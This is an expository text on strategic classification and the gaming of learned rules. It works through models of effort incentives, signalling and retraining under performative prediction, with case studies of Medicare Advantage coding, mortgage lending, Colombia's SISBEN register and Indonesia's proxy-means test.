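A rule-maker who knows how effort turns into features can sometimes make honest effort the best choice, even when cheating is easier. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a teacher sees a test score and a homework score. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each.

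If only the test counts, an hour of cheating earns 3 points and an hour of studying earns only 2. If each score makes up half the grade, an hour of studying still earns 2 points but an hour of cheating or copying earns 1.5, so the student studies. When scores rise in a straight line with time spent, as they do here, any weight on the test between one third and two thirds makes studying the best choice. Cheating and copying can't replace studying in less time, because matching one hour of study takes two thirds of an hour of each, or 80 minutes in total.

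If cheating and copying each gave 5 points an hour, the student could replace an hour of study with 48 minutes of cheating and copying. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that no grading scheme can then make the student study, as long as higher scores never lower the grade. They also proved that if any such scheme can produce a given mix of effort, a simple weighted sum of the scores can too, so the teacher doesn't need a more complicated formula to get it.

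The same reasoning applies to restaurants that want a high rank on a review site. An owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in at the door, but better food raises both the reviews and the number of visitors. A site that balances the two measures gives the owner more reason to improve the food.

The teacher in this model knows exactly how many points each kind of effort earns. As Miller and colleagues point out, knowing which efforts lead to improvement is causal knowledge. The students also know the grading scheme and respond perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the assumptions about students by studying people who may not fully understand the rule or what causes what. It also assumes that they aim to pass a cut-off with reasonably high probability, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan's student always wants a higher score.

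### When manipulation makes a feature more informative

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes a case in which people change a feature without changing the outcome, and this makes the feature a better predictor of the outcome. An employer cannot see how productive applicants are. Half would produce 1 and the other half 2. In this example, education does not affect productivity, but $y$ units of it cost the more productive applicants $y/2$ and the others $y$.

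The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive people get no education if $2 - y^* < 1$, and more productive people get $y^*$ units if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both conditions hold for any $y^*$ between 1 and 2. The employer can then tell exactly how productive each applicant is from their education, which would have been useless for this if nobody had responded to the pay scale.

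The information is expensive. Without education as a signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With $y^*$ at 1.2, productive people keep 1.4 after costs and the others get 1, so everybody is worse off. Raising $y^*$ to 1.8 leaves productive people with 1.1 and tells the employer nothing new. (If productive people were only a fifth of applicants, the average would be 1.2, and they would gain from signalling at $y^* = 1.2$.)

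This sorting depends on the feature being easier to change for people with the better outcome. The borrower who pays off 800 dollars for a week may send a weak signal, because somebody close to default might not have 800 dollars. But how easily people can change a feature often depends on something else, such as money or knowing the right people. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) modelled people who differ both in how they would act if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can game. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about their ability to game and less about how they would naturally have acted. Whether manipulation helps or harms a rule therefore depends partly on who can do it easily.

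### Who pays for a stricter rule

Suppose a lender wants borrowers whose natural score is at least 60, and anyone can add up to 10 points by opening and closing accounts in the right order. The lender can raise its cut-off from 60 to 70. People below 60 can no longer reach it, so the lender makes no mistakes. But a reliable borrower with a score of 62 must now add 8 meaningless points to get a loan she already deserved.

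In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define *social burden* as the average effort or expense that qualified people would need to be accepted. They proved that whenever an institution becomes more accurate by raising its cut-off to counter gaming, the social burden rises. The proof assumes that a better expected outcome always takes more effort or expense to reach. They suggest choosing a cut-off between one set without regard to gaming and one set high enough to defeat it. For example, an aid organisation that must ration help after a disaster cannot ignore false claims, but the people who need help most may be the least able to prove their need.

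Milli and colleagues also studied 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher cut-off would put a larger burden on them. This gap in burden grew as the cut-off rose, whatever the researchers assumed it would cost to raise a score by one point. Because those costs were assumed, the results show the direction of the effect better than its size. The researchers add that some qualified people may decide not to apply, in which case a rule designed to stop gaming will have caused sorting.

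People also differ in how far they can move a feature. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, give the example of courses for the SAT, the US college admissions test, which richer families can more easily afford. In the lending example, suppose group A members can add 20 points and group B members only 10. The right cut-off would be 80 for A and 70 for B, but the lender has to use the same cut-off for everybody. If it picks 75, it accepts A members with natural scores from 55, five points too low, and rejects B members with natural scores below 65, including some who are qualified.

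Hu and colleagues proved that, in their model, a sensible decision-maker wrongly accepts only members of the advantaged group and wrongly rejects only members of the disadvantaged one, even if it knows how hard it is for each person to game the rule.

Paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs can leave that group worse off. In one example from Hu and colleagues, with scores from 0 to 1, the decision-maker at first sets the cut-off at 0.398 and judges every member of group B correctly. It then chooses to pay 44 percent of B's costs and raise the cut-off to 0.546. Qualified B members with natural scores between 0.3 and 0.348 now miss out, and those who still get in pay more than before despite the subsidy. Group A is also worse off, and only the decision-maker gains. Hu and colleagues note that a decision-maker can avoid this by not becoming stricter when it offers the subsidy.

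Employers can treat two groups unequally even when both face the same education costs. In Spence's model, an employer might expect 1.1 units of education from productive men and 1.9 from equally productive women. Both beliefs would fit all the data he later collects, and after education costs the women would keep 1.05 and the men 1.45. If his beliefs drove a group out of the market, he would get no data that could correct them.

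Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, study fairness when people respond to a rule by really changing what they do. Earlier research had shown that two standards of fairness usually conflict. One requires equal error rates across groups, and the other requires a favourable decision to be equally reliable evidence about members of each group. They conflict when the groups differ in how often they have the outcome, such as complying with a regulation. Penn and Patty show that an institution can sometimes adjust the stakes, such as the size of a fine, until both groups comply equally often. It can then meet both standards, but two people who receive the same decision may face different penalties because they belong to different groups. Fines that rise with income already work this way, though a fine that depended on race would be much harder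 to defend.

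## What happened when predictive formulas became binding rules

Since 2004 the US government has paid private Medicare insurers by a formula fitted to past medical records, making Medicare one of the longest-running tests of a learned rule. Older Americans can choose traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or Medicare Advantage, in which it pays a private insurer a fixed sum to cover each member's care. According to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, 55 percent of eligible people were in private plans in 2025. The plans will receive about 615 billion dollars in 2026.

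The fixed sum has to depend on health, or insurers would profit by enrolling healthy people. In the 1990s it depended on little more than age, sex and similar facts, which accounted for 1 percent of the variation in people's spending. The 2004 formula added diagnoses. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, regresses the spending of people in traditional Medicare in one year on the conditions their doctors recorded the year before, grouped into about seventy categories. This gives each person a *risk score*, with an average of 1. If the local rate is $10,000, an insurer receives $13,000 for a member with a score of 1.3 and keeps what it does not spend.

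### Insurers looked for members who were cheap for their score

*How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2014) reports that the new formula accounted for 11 percent of the variation in spending. Insurers could probably predict at least 20 to 25 percent, so they could find people who would cost less than the formula paid for them.

A three-person example from the paper shows how a better formula can cost the government more. A healthy person costs 5, a cancer patient in remission costs 6, and a cancer patient having chemotherapy costs 13. The insurer must accept everyone, but it can use advertising and extra benefits to attract the people it wants. Attracting a healthy person costs it 1, and attracting a particular kind of cancer patient costs it 2.

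| Person | Cost of care | Payment, old formula | Profit, old formula | Payment, new formula | Profit, new formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Cancer, in remission | 6 | 8 | 0 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Cancer, in chemotherapy | 13 | 8 | −7 | 9.5 | −5.5 |

Under the old formula, the government pays the insurer the overall average cost for everyone, so the insurer recruits healthy people. When the new formula pays the average cost of cancer patients for each person with cancer, the insurer recruits patients in remission. The overpayment rises from 3 to 3.5, but the insurer's profit falls because these patients are harder to find.

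If the two cancer patients cost 7 and 12 instead, the overpayment falls to 2.5 and the new formula saves money. So the result depends on how much costs vary among people with the same score, and costs vary far more among the sick than among the healthy. Thomas Scully, who ran CMS until 2003, said of the old system that "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000".

Brown and colleagues used survey data on Medicare members from 1994 to 2006 to compare people who moved to a private plan with people who stayed in traditional Medicare. Before 2004, movers had cost $2,847 a year less than stayers, and this gap hardly changed afterwards. But the movers' risk scores, which had been 0.305 below those of stayers, rose by 0.106. Insurers were now getting people whose scores indicated worse health but who still cost just as little relative to stayers. Relative to their risk scores,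 these movers cost over $1,200 less than earlier movers had.

Brown and colleagues also calculated the scores earlier movers would have had under the new formula, and found that these would have predicted their costs well. The formula would therefore have passed a test on people who joined private plans before 2004, but it failed on those who joined once it was in force. A rougher calculation, with wide margins of error, supports this finding. By that estimate, overpayments fell by about 700 dollars a year for members who had joined before 2004 and rose by 1,500 to 2,000 dollars for those who joined later.

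The survey could not show how insurers found these people, but the people they recruited came from groups that the formula overpaid for. The formula put breast, prostate and colorectal cancer in a single category, although treating breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less than treating prostate cancer. After 2004, women in this category became more likely to join private plans, while men did not. Hispanic people with heart failure cost $3,500 less than the formula paid for them. Insurers hold detailed claims data on their own members, so they could find such overpayments and direct their advertising at the groups concerned.

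The total effect of selection is less certain. Using deaths as a proxy for costs, Brown and colleagues estimated that selection raised overpayments by $317 per member a year. They put the full increase in overpayments at $736 or more, about 9 percent of average spending, but over half of that came from separate decisions to pay private plans more. For 2007 and 2008, one analysis found that selection was as strong as before and another found that it had weakened. Brown and colleagues suggest that any decline may have occurred because Medicare by then paid insurers so generously that they could profit from almost anyone and had less need to choose their members.

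### Insurers recorded more diagnoses

Insurers can also raise the risk scores of their existing members. Extra diagnoses increase what a private plan is paid, but they do not affect most payments to doctors in traditional Medicare. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) estimated that people in private plans have risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have in traditional Medicare.

This was hard to separate from selection, because a plan with high scores may just have sicker members. Geruso and Layton avoided the problem by averaging scores across everyone in a county, whichever system they were in. If people only move between the two systems, the county's average score stays the same. But if private plans add 10 percent to every member's score, an average that would otherwise be 1 will be 1.02 when the plans cover 20 percent of the county and 1.05 when they cover half. Average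 scores did rise as private plans' share grew.

*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, describes how insurers find the extra diagnoses. They often reward members for completing health assessments, and they search medical records, sometimes with AI tools, for conditions that doctors did not report. These searches raise the payment for one in six members.

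MedPAC lists fraud among the causes, but also more thorough recording of conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare may leave out. A correct diagnosis can still lead to an overpayment. Suppose doctors in traditional Medicare record depression only when it is serious enough to add 3,000 dollars to a patient's costs, so the formula pays 3,000 dollars for it. An insurer then finds a note of mild depression in a member's file. The insurer collects 3,000 dollars for a condition that adds 300 dollars to her costs.

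Removing someone else's unpaid bill from a credit record makes the score a better prediction, but recording a patient's mild depression makes the patient's score a worse one because CMS fitted the formula to records that omitted mild cases.

### What recalibration changed

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion, or 14 percent, more on private plans in 2026 than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. It attributes $57 billion to selection and $22 billion to coding. Other factors, on balance, reduce the total by about $3 billion. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC findings versus the insurance industry* lists quality bonuses and the rules for setting local rates among these factors.

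Not all of the $57 billion is a response to the formula. MedPAC counts any tendency of private-plan members to cost less than their scores predict, whatever the reason. For example, some people rarely see a doctor even when they are ill, and they might prefer one of these plans under any formula.

By law, CMS must deduct at least 5.9 percent from private plans' scores to offset extra coding, and it has never deducted more. MedPAC projects that scores in 2026 will be about 10 percent too high before the deduction and 4 percent too high after it. The deduction is the same for every insurer. In 2024, 16 percent of members were in plans that coded less than the deduction allows for, while eight insurers had scores more than 20 percent too high. An insurer that codes sparingly is therefore at a disadvantage, because its rivals can spend their extra money on benefits that attract more members.

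The industry disputes MedPAC's figures. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for private plans, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at only 1.5 to 2 percent. The Congressional Budget Office is closer to MedPAC. According to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026), the office estimates that coding still adds about 4 percent after the deduction, and that federal spending on a person rises by about 15 percent if they switch to a private plan.

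The Budget Office puts the difference in average spending per member lower, at 7 percent, according to Becker's *Medicare Advantage enrollment share to reach 57% by 2036*. The two figures are compatible because people in private plans would have cost less than average in traditional Medicare. The 15 percent comes from a review of existing research, so it is not fully independent support for MedPAC.

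Private plans submit bids stating what they expect to spend on care, and these give MedPAC another reason to think its estimate is about right. Before adjusting for selection and coding, the 2026 bids imply that plans cut medical spending by 28 percent compared with traditional Medicare. After adjusting for both, MedPAC gets 18 percent, much nearer to the 12 to 16 percent found in recent studies. Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn't Over*, note that estimates of the overpayment vary but that few people dispute that plans are overpaid.

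From 2024 to 2026, CMS phased in V28, a new version of the formula designed to make payments less sensitive to differences in coding. The change worked, at least at first. MedPAC estimates that V28 reduced the coding difference by 2.9 percentage points in each year of the phase-in. Payments to private plans fell from 21 percent above the cost of traditional Medicare in 2023 to 14 percent above it in 2026.

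Insurers responded by cutting their bids for the standard benefits, from about 98 percent of the cost of traditional Medicare in 2024 to 95 percent in 2026. The lower a plan bids, the more Medicare gives it for extra benefits. This money reached a record $222 per member a month in 2026 despite the new formula, V28. MedPAC (2026) warned in a June conference presentation that coding could also change in future years as insurers get used to the formula.

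CMS proposed to refit V28 for 2027 using diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024 instead of data from 2018 and 2019, as MedPAC (2026) explained in a letter to the agency. CMS dropped this plan in April 2026. According to Cozeva's *CMS 2027 Final Notice*, a software vendor's summary, dropping it raised the expected average increase in insurers' revenue from 0.09 to 2.48 percent.

Refitting the formula would have updated the payment for each condition, but it would not have measured how much spending the insurers' extra diagnoses predict. This is because CMS fits the formula to people in traditional Medicare, whose doctors have little reason to look for more diagnoses.

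CMS went ahead with a rule that excludes diagnoses found by searching records unless they are linked to a visit. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments as CMS Backs Off* reports that this should cut payments by 1.5 percent on average, even with an exemption for members who switch insurers. American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* cites an official estimate that this rule and another excluding diagnoses from audio-only appointments will together save $6.84 billion.

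Brookings (2026) cautioned in a letter to CMS that insurers may recover some of the excluded diagnoses by other routes, such as asking a doctor to record the condition at the member's next appointment. CMS also proposed changes to its audits in November 2026. It expects them to recover about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). Stricter audits may encourage selection. They did so in a simulated hospital in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where closing off false coding more than doubled the selection of easy patients.

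### Lenders stopped asking questions

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, US mortgage lenders sold more and more of their loans to investors. Investors could not meet the borrowers, so they relied on a few reported features, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Statistical models fitted to older loans used these features to predict default rates.

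Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied loans made to borrowers with weak credit between 1997 and 2006. Lenders that keep their loans have a reason to find out unreported facts, such as whether a borrower is likely to lose her job, but lenders that plan to sell gain little from doing so because the price depends on the borrower's reported features. Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, explain that as lenders sell more loans and collect less of this information, estimates based on old loans understate default rates on new ones.

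In a hypothetical example, 100 people with a credit score of 620 apply for a loan. Fifty have secure jobs and a 5 percent chance of default, and the other fifty have insecure jobs and a 25 percent chance. A careful lender asks about their jobs and lends to all of the first fifty but only ten of the others. About five of its 60 loans default, so a model fitted to those loans predicts a default rate of about 8 percent for a score of 620. Another lender, which sells its loans, lends to all 100, and fifteen of them default, nearly twice the predicted rate. Every reported score is correct, but the second lender has changed which applicants with that score get loans, which is a kind of sorting.

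Rajan, Seru and Vig found that lenders came to base interest rates only on the features they reported to investors. Interest rates also became worse predictors of default. A model fitted to the early years, when lenders sold fewer loans, underestimated later defaults, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most.

Falling house prices also caused defaults in the later years, so lenders were not responsible for the whole error. But house prices do not easily explain why interest rates stopped reflecting what lenders could have learned about borrowers. Rajan, Seru and Vig warned that regulations which rely on default models could fail in the same way.

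### Officials learned Colombia's poverty formula

In the 1990s Colombia began interviewing households for a national register of the poor, known by its Spanish acronym, SISBEN. Each household received a score from 0 to 100 based on its housing, possessions, schooling, work and similar features, and poorer households scored lower. In towns, a score of 47 or less made a household eligible for subsidised health insurance and other programmes. Municipal governments ran the interviews, while much of the money came from the national budget.

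In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) counted how many households received each score. If nobody tampers with the scores, these counts should change smoothly, with about as many households just below the cut-off as just above it, and in the early years they did. After local officials received the formula in the late 1990s, a sharp break appeared at the cut-off, with far more households just below it than just above.

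Households could have lied about their possessions all along, but without the formula they could not tell how much a lie would change their score. A pile-up of scores exactly at the cut-off suggests that someone knew how many points each answer was worth. The pile-up was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were using eligibility to win votes. Even before officials had the formula, some local politicians timed the interviews around elections.

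Camacho and Conover estimate that the manipulation cost about 7 percent of Colombia's health and social security budget. That is the cost of covering people who should not have qualified, but it does not show how well off they were. A household with a true score of 49 is hardly richer than one with a score of 46, but an official who can change the answers on file can just as easily get a much richer household under the cut-off.

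The Colombian records give unusually direct evidence about the effect of knowing a formula, because officials controlled the interviews both before and after they received it. Programmes that used the score were also growing at about that time, so the reward for a low score may have risen too. A larger reward could explain some extra cheating, but it would not have enabled anyone to place a score just under 47.

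### Indonesian households hid televisions but kept buying them

A proxy-means test estimates how poor a household is from things that are easy to observe, because many poor people have no payslips or tax records. *The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) mostly did not confirm a version of the fear suggested by the Colombian case, that any poverty score based on possessions will soon break down.

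One worry was that people would lie. A more harmful possibility was that families might go without a television because they could lose their benefits for owning one, in which case the rule would make poor people live worse than they need to.

The researchers worked with the Indonesian government on a census of 25 million households that the government used to decide who should get help. In randomly chosen provinces, the census included extra questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards. Because the provinces were chosen at random, later differences between those with and without the extra questions should reflect the questions rather than wealth or local politics. None of the other three cases has such a clean comparison.

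Six months later, in a separate survey, households in the provinces with the extra questions reported fewer televisions. Television sales had not changed, which suggests that households were hiding televisions rather than no longer buying them. The number of SIM cards that people actually had did not change either. The difference in reported televisions later faded.

Households therefore gamed the question, but apparently only by lying, and only for a time. This is good evidence against the idea that poor people reorganise their lives to suit the questions on government forms. The damage was small even though households had an incentive to adapt, which is also a reason to doubt predictions of collapse that rest only on such an incentive.

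The experiment compared whole provinces, of which Indonesia has only a few dozen, so it could have missed a small fall in sales. It also added only a couple of items to a long list of questions. A government might see a stronger response if it announced that owning a television would disqualify a family. But real proxy-means tests usually rely on many items, each with a modest weight, so the experiment is closer to normal practice.

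### Why the damage was larger in some cases

| Case | Who adapted | What they stood to gain | What they knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Insurers | Higher payments across many members | The whole formula, and their own members' costs | Payments 14 percent too high in 2026, partly through adaptation |
| US mortgages | Lenders | Income from loans they could sell on | Which features investors saw | Models underestimated defaults |
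| Colombia | Local officials | Probably votes | The whole formula, from the late 1990s | Manipulation worth about 7 percent of the budget |
| Indonesia | Households | A better chance of benefits for one family | Which possessions the census asked about | Fewer televisions reported for a time, no fall in sales |

Intermediaries such as insurers did most of the damage. They can spread the cost of studying a formula over many people. An insurer with a million members that spends $10 million searching medical records breaks even if the payments it receives rise by $10 per member. A family would have to do the same work for a single benefit.

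The intermediaries also avoided much of the cost of a wrong prediction. Colombian officials could give away benefits that the national budget paid for, and mortgage lenders passed the risk of default on to investors. Insurers do pay for their members' care, but recording an extra diagnosis does not make a member more expensive to treat. Geruso and Layton found that coding was more intense where insurers and doctors were more closely integrated, presumably because a doctor who works for an insurer has more reason to record what the insurer wants.

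A calculation shows why Indonesian families might buy a television but hide it. Suppose a television is worth 10 dollars a month to a family and the benefit is worth 20. The family does not know the formula and guesses there is a 5 percent chance the television will decide its case. By giving up the television, the family would gain an average of 1 dollar a month in benefits but lose the 10 dollars the television is worth to it. By not reporting the television, it would gain the same 1 dollar and lose almost nothing. If the family knew the television would disqualify it, giving up the television would gain it 20 dollars a month, and it might not buy one.

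People who know a formula can game it more easily and gain more by doing so. Knowing the formula matters most when a rule has a cut-off, because people need the exact weights to be sure of ending up on the right side. Rough knowledge is enough when each change earns a little more money, as with Medicare diagnoses. For example, in a Kenyan field experiment by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, people changed how they used their phones when a formula based on phone use determined what they were paid.

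The people with most to gain may also be those whom the rule most needs to judge correctly. In Gamba and Hennesy's model of lending, the interest rate $\rho$ depends on the predicted chance of repayment $p$, the share $l$ that the lender recovers after a default and the return $r$ that it requires:

$$1+\rho = l + \frac{1+r-l}{p}$$

Suppose a lender recovers half the loan when a borrower defaults and requires an expected return of 5 percent. A borrower who raises her predicted chance of repayment from 70 to 75 percent cuts her interest rate from 28.6 to 23.3 percent, while one who raises it from 90 to 95 percent cuts hers only from 11.1 to 7.9 percent. If gaming the score is equally hard for both, the weaker borrower will therefore do more of it.

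Four cases cannot show how much each condition matters by itself. The Medicare and Colombian formulas combined large rewards, full knowledge and powerful intermediaries, while the Indonesian census had none of these. The welfare office with its published limit of 800 dollars falls in between, because every applicant knows the limit but no official gains votes by altering the forms. Gaming would be a greater concern if firms began to fill in the forms for a share of the benefit.

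## What gaming does to a learned rule, and whether retraining repairs it

Officials who find that people are gaming a formula can refit it to newer data. Whether this helps depends on how easily people can game the formula and how much they differ in that ability. The example below uses invented numbers and simplifies the model in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019).

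### When half of the applicants can game

Suppose the welfare office wants to pay each household according to its monthly need but sees only the bills that the household reports. All figures are in hundreds of dollars above or below the average, so need has a mean of 0, and its variance is 1. The office pays

$$\text{payment} = w \times \text{reported bills} + c$$

In the old records, nothing depended on the bills, and the bills matched need exactly. The best fit is therefore $w = 1$ and $c = 0$, with no error.

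Once the rule is in force, reporting an extra 100 dollars of bills brings in $w$ times 100 dollars. Half of the households have no way to inflate their bills. The other half can inflate them by an amount $b$, but the effort and risk offset $b^2/4$ of what they gain. Their net gain is $wb - b^2/4$, which is largest at $b = 2w$. The two halves are equally needy.

With $w = 1$, the office overpays the gaming half by 200 dollars, because they report bills 200 dollars too high, and pays the other half correctly. The mean squared error is $(4 + 0)/2 = 2$. The office will probably notice that its average payment has risen by 100 dollars, and it can lower the formula's constant by 100 dollars to correct this. Gaming households then get 100 dollars too much and the others get 100 dollars too little, so the error falls to 1. The formula was perfect in the old records, but its error now equals the variance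 of need, which is the error the office would have if it ignored the bills and paid everyone the same amount.

If every household had inflated its bills by 100 dollars, the same correction would have removed the whole error, because the differences between their reports would still have equalled the differences between their needs. The households would still have wasted some effort.

An unequal shift does more damage because it destroys information. Suppose one household needs 100 dollars more than average and cannot game, and another needs 100 dollars less than average and can game. With $w = 1$, both report bills 100 dollars above average, so no formula based on bills can tell them apart. Frankel and Kartik call this *muddled information*, because a high report may reflect either high need or an ability to game. With $w = 0.5$, the second household would inflate its bills by only 100 dollars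 and report 100 dollars less than the first.

"Muddled Information" also showed that letting more observers see people's actions can make the information worse for those who already use it. In the example, suppose a second agency starts paying households based on the same reported bills, with the same weight. Inflating a bill is now worth twice as much, so gaming households inflate by $4w$. The welfare office's payments become less accurate even though its own rule has not changed.

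### Fitting the rule again

*Retraining* means refitting a rule on data collected while its previous version was in force. To retrain its rule, the office sends caseworkers to measure real need in a new sample, then fits a new line relating that need to the inflated bills.

The new weight is the covariance of need and reported bills divided by the variance of reported bills. The covariance is still 1. The variance is 1 from need plus $w^2$ from gaming, since half of the households add $2w$ and half add nothing. So the office replaces $w$ with

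$$\frac{1}{1+w^2}$$

The error of any weight can be worked out in a similar way. Once the office has corrected the constant, a household with need $\eta$ gets $w\eta + w^2$ if it games and $w\eta - w^2$ if it does not. The mean squared difference from $\eta$ is

$$(1-w)^2 + w^4$$

The first term is the loss from responding too little to need, and the second is the loss from gaming. The table applies if the office corrects the constant as soon as each weight takes effect.

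| Weight in force | Error | Weight from the next fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 0.68 (after many rounds) | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The first retraining halves the weight because the data contain a lot of gaming. At the lower weight people game less, so reported bills become a better guide to need and the next retraining raises the weight. The swings get smaller, and the weight settles at 0.68. The result is a *stable rule*, meaning that retraining leaves it unchanged because it is already the best fit to the behaviour it causes.

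Retraining removes about two thirds of the error, but two households with the same need still receive payments that differ by 93 dollars if only one of them can game the rule. When two households are equally able to game it, one that needs 100 dollars more gets only 68 dollars more.

Retraining also produced better rules along the way than the one it ended on, since weights of 0.50 and 0.61 both give smaller errors than 0.68. Each fit finds the best weight for the behaviour in the latest data, without accounting for how the new weight will change that behaviour. An office that accounted for this change would choose 0.59 in advance.

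Suppose gaming is three times as easy, with a cost of $b^2/12$. Households that can game inflate their bills by $6w$, and the new weight after each fit is $1/(1+9w^2)$. Starting from 1, the weight goes to 0.10, 0.92, 0.12 and 0.89, and eventually alternates between 0.87 and 0.13. The error is then 5.2 in one round and 0.8 in the next. The average error is three times what it would be if the rule ignored the bills.

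A stable weight still exists, at 0.40 with an error of 0.60, but retraining moves the weight away from it. If the weight is 0.010 too high, the next fit makes it about 0.012 too low, so the gap grows. The gap shrinks in the original example, where the next fit would be only about 0.006 too low. It starts to grow once gaming is more than twice as easy as in that example.

### When retraining settles

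Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) gave a general account of such feedback in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if using it changes the data it is about. Gaming is one way this happens, but there are others. For instance, if a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may fill it.

Let $\theta$ stand for all the numbers in a rule, such as $w$ and $c$. The *distribution map* $D(\theta)$ gives the population of features and outcomes that results when rule $\theta$ is in force. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the loss, such as the squared error, for a person with data $Z$, the *performative risk* of a rule is its average loss on the data it causes:

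$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

An *optimal* rule has the lowest performative risk. A stable rule $\theta_S$ meets a different condition:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here the data stay fixed at $D(\theta_S)$ while $\theta$ varies. In the welfare example, 0.59 is optimal and 0.68 is stable. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that a stable rule corresponds to a Nash equilibrium in game theory, where each side's choice is best given the other's. An optimal rule corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the rule-maker commits first, taking the other side's response into account.

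Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable rule if

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the rule changes by one unit. The curvature $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises as a rule moves away from the best fit. When the loss rises sharply, a small change in the data cannot move the best fit far. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the rule changes. Retraining converges if people's response is weak enough relative to how firmly the data determine the rule.

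Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable rule by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Removing 99 percent of the distance takes at most seven rounds if that number is 0.5, and up to 44 if it is 0.9. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the same number determines whether a forecaster can attach valid margins of error to predictions once the system has settled.

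Perdomo and colleagues showed that if any one of these assumptions fails, retraining can go on forever without settling. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that the guaranteed speed of convergence cannot be improved as long as each fit uses only the latest round of data. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, obtained a similar convergence guarantee for neural networks by assuming that the data depend on a model's predictions and not directly on its weights.

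Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation with 18,357 credit records. They let borrowers change three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, without changing whether they would default. Retraining settled in a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly, but never settled when they responded strongly. Every simulated borrower shifted a given feature by the same amount, so the data still contained all the information the lender needed. Retraining can therefore fail to settle even when gaming removes no information.

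The condition also rules out responses that change abruptly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, which help pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. A tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a pupil gets help, so the real chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off.

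An extreme case shows why a stable rule may not exist. Suppose a school tutors a class only if it forecasts that at most half the pupils will graduate. Everybody graduates with tutoring, and nobody graduates without it. If the school forecasts 100 percent, it doesn't tutor the class and nobody graduates. It then forecasts 0 percent for the next class, tutors it, and everybody graduates. Retraining on the latest class alternates between these two forecasts forever, and no other forecast would come true either.

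### Ways to make it settle

One remedy is to retrain on older data along with the newest. Khorsandi and colleagues proved that fitting to the average of the last two rounds can make retraining settle under somewhat stronger responses. In their version of the condition, the limit rises from 1 to about 1.155. The gain can be larger in particular cases. In the welfare example with easy gaming, pooling the last two rounds stops the endless alternation and brings the weight to 0.40, but the weight takes about 25 rounds to come within 0.03 of that figure and stay there.

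Farina and Perdomo go further and use the whole history. If the school fits its forecast to all previous classes, the forecasts run 100, 0, 50, 67, 50, 60, 50 and 57 percent, and get closer to 50. None of these rules is stable on its own. But Farina and Perdomo proved that if a suitable learning method produces the rules, a random draw from the past ones becomes as close to stable as one likes, however people respond. Stable here means that no fixed rule would have had a smaller average loss on the data that the mixture of rules caused.

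This theorem is strong, but it is of little use to the school, because the forecast is close to 50 percent every year while either everybody graduates or nobody does. To apply the theorem in a welfare system, the office would also have to assign each applicant at random to one of many old formulas.

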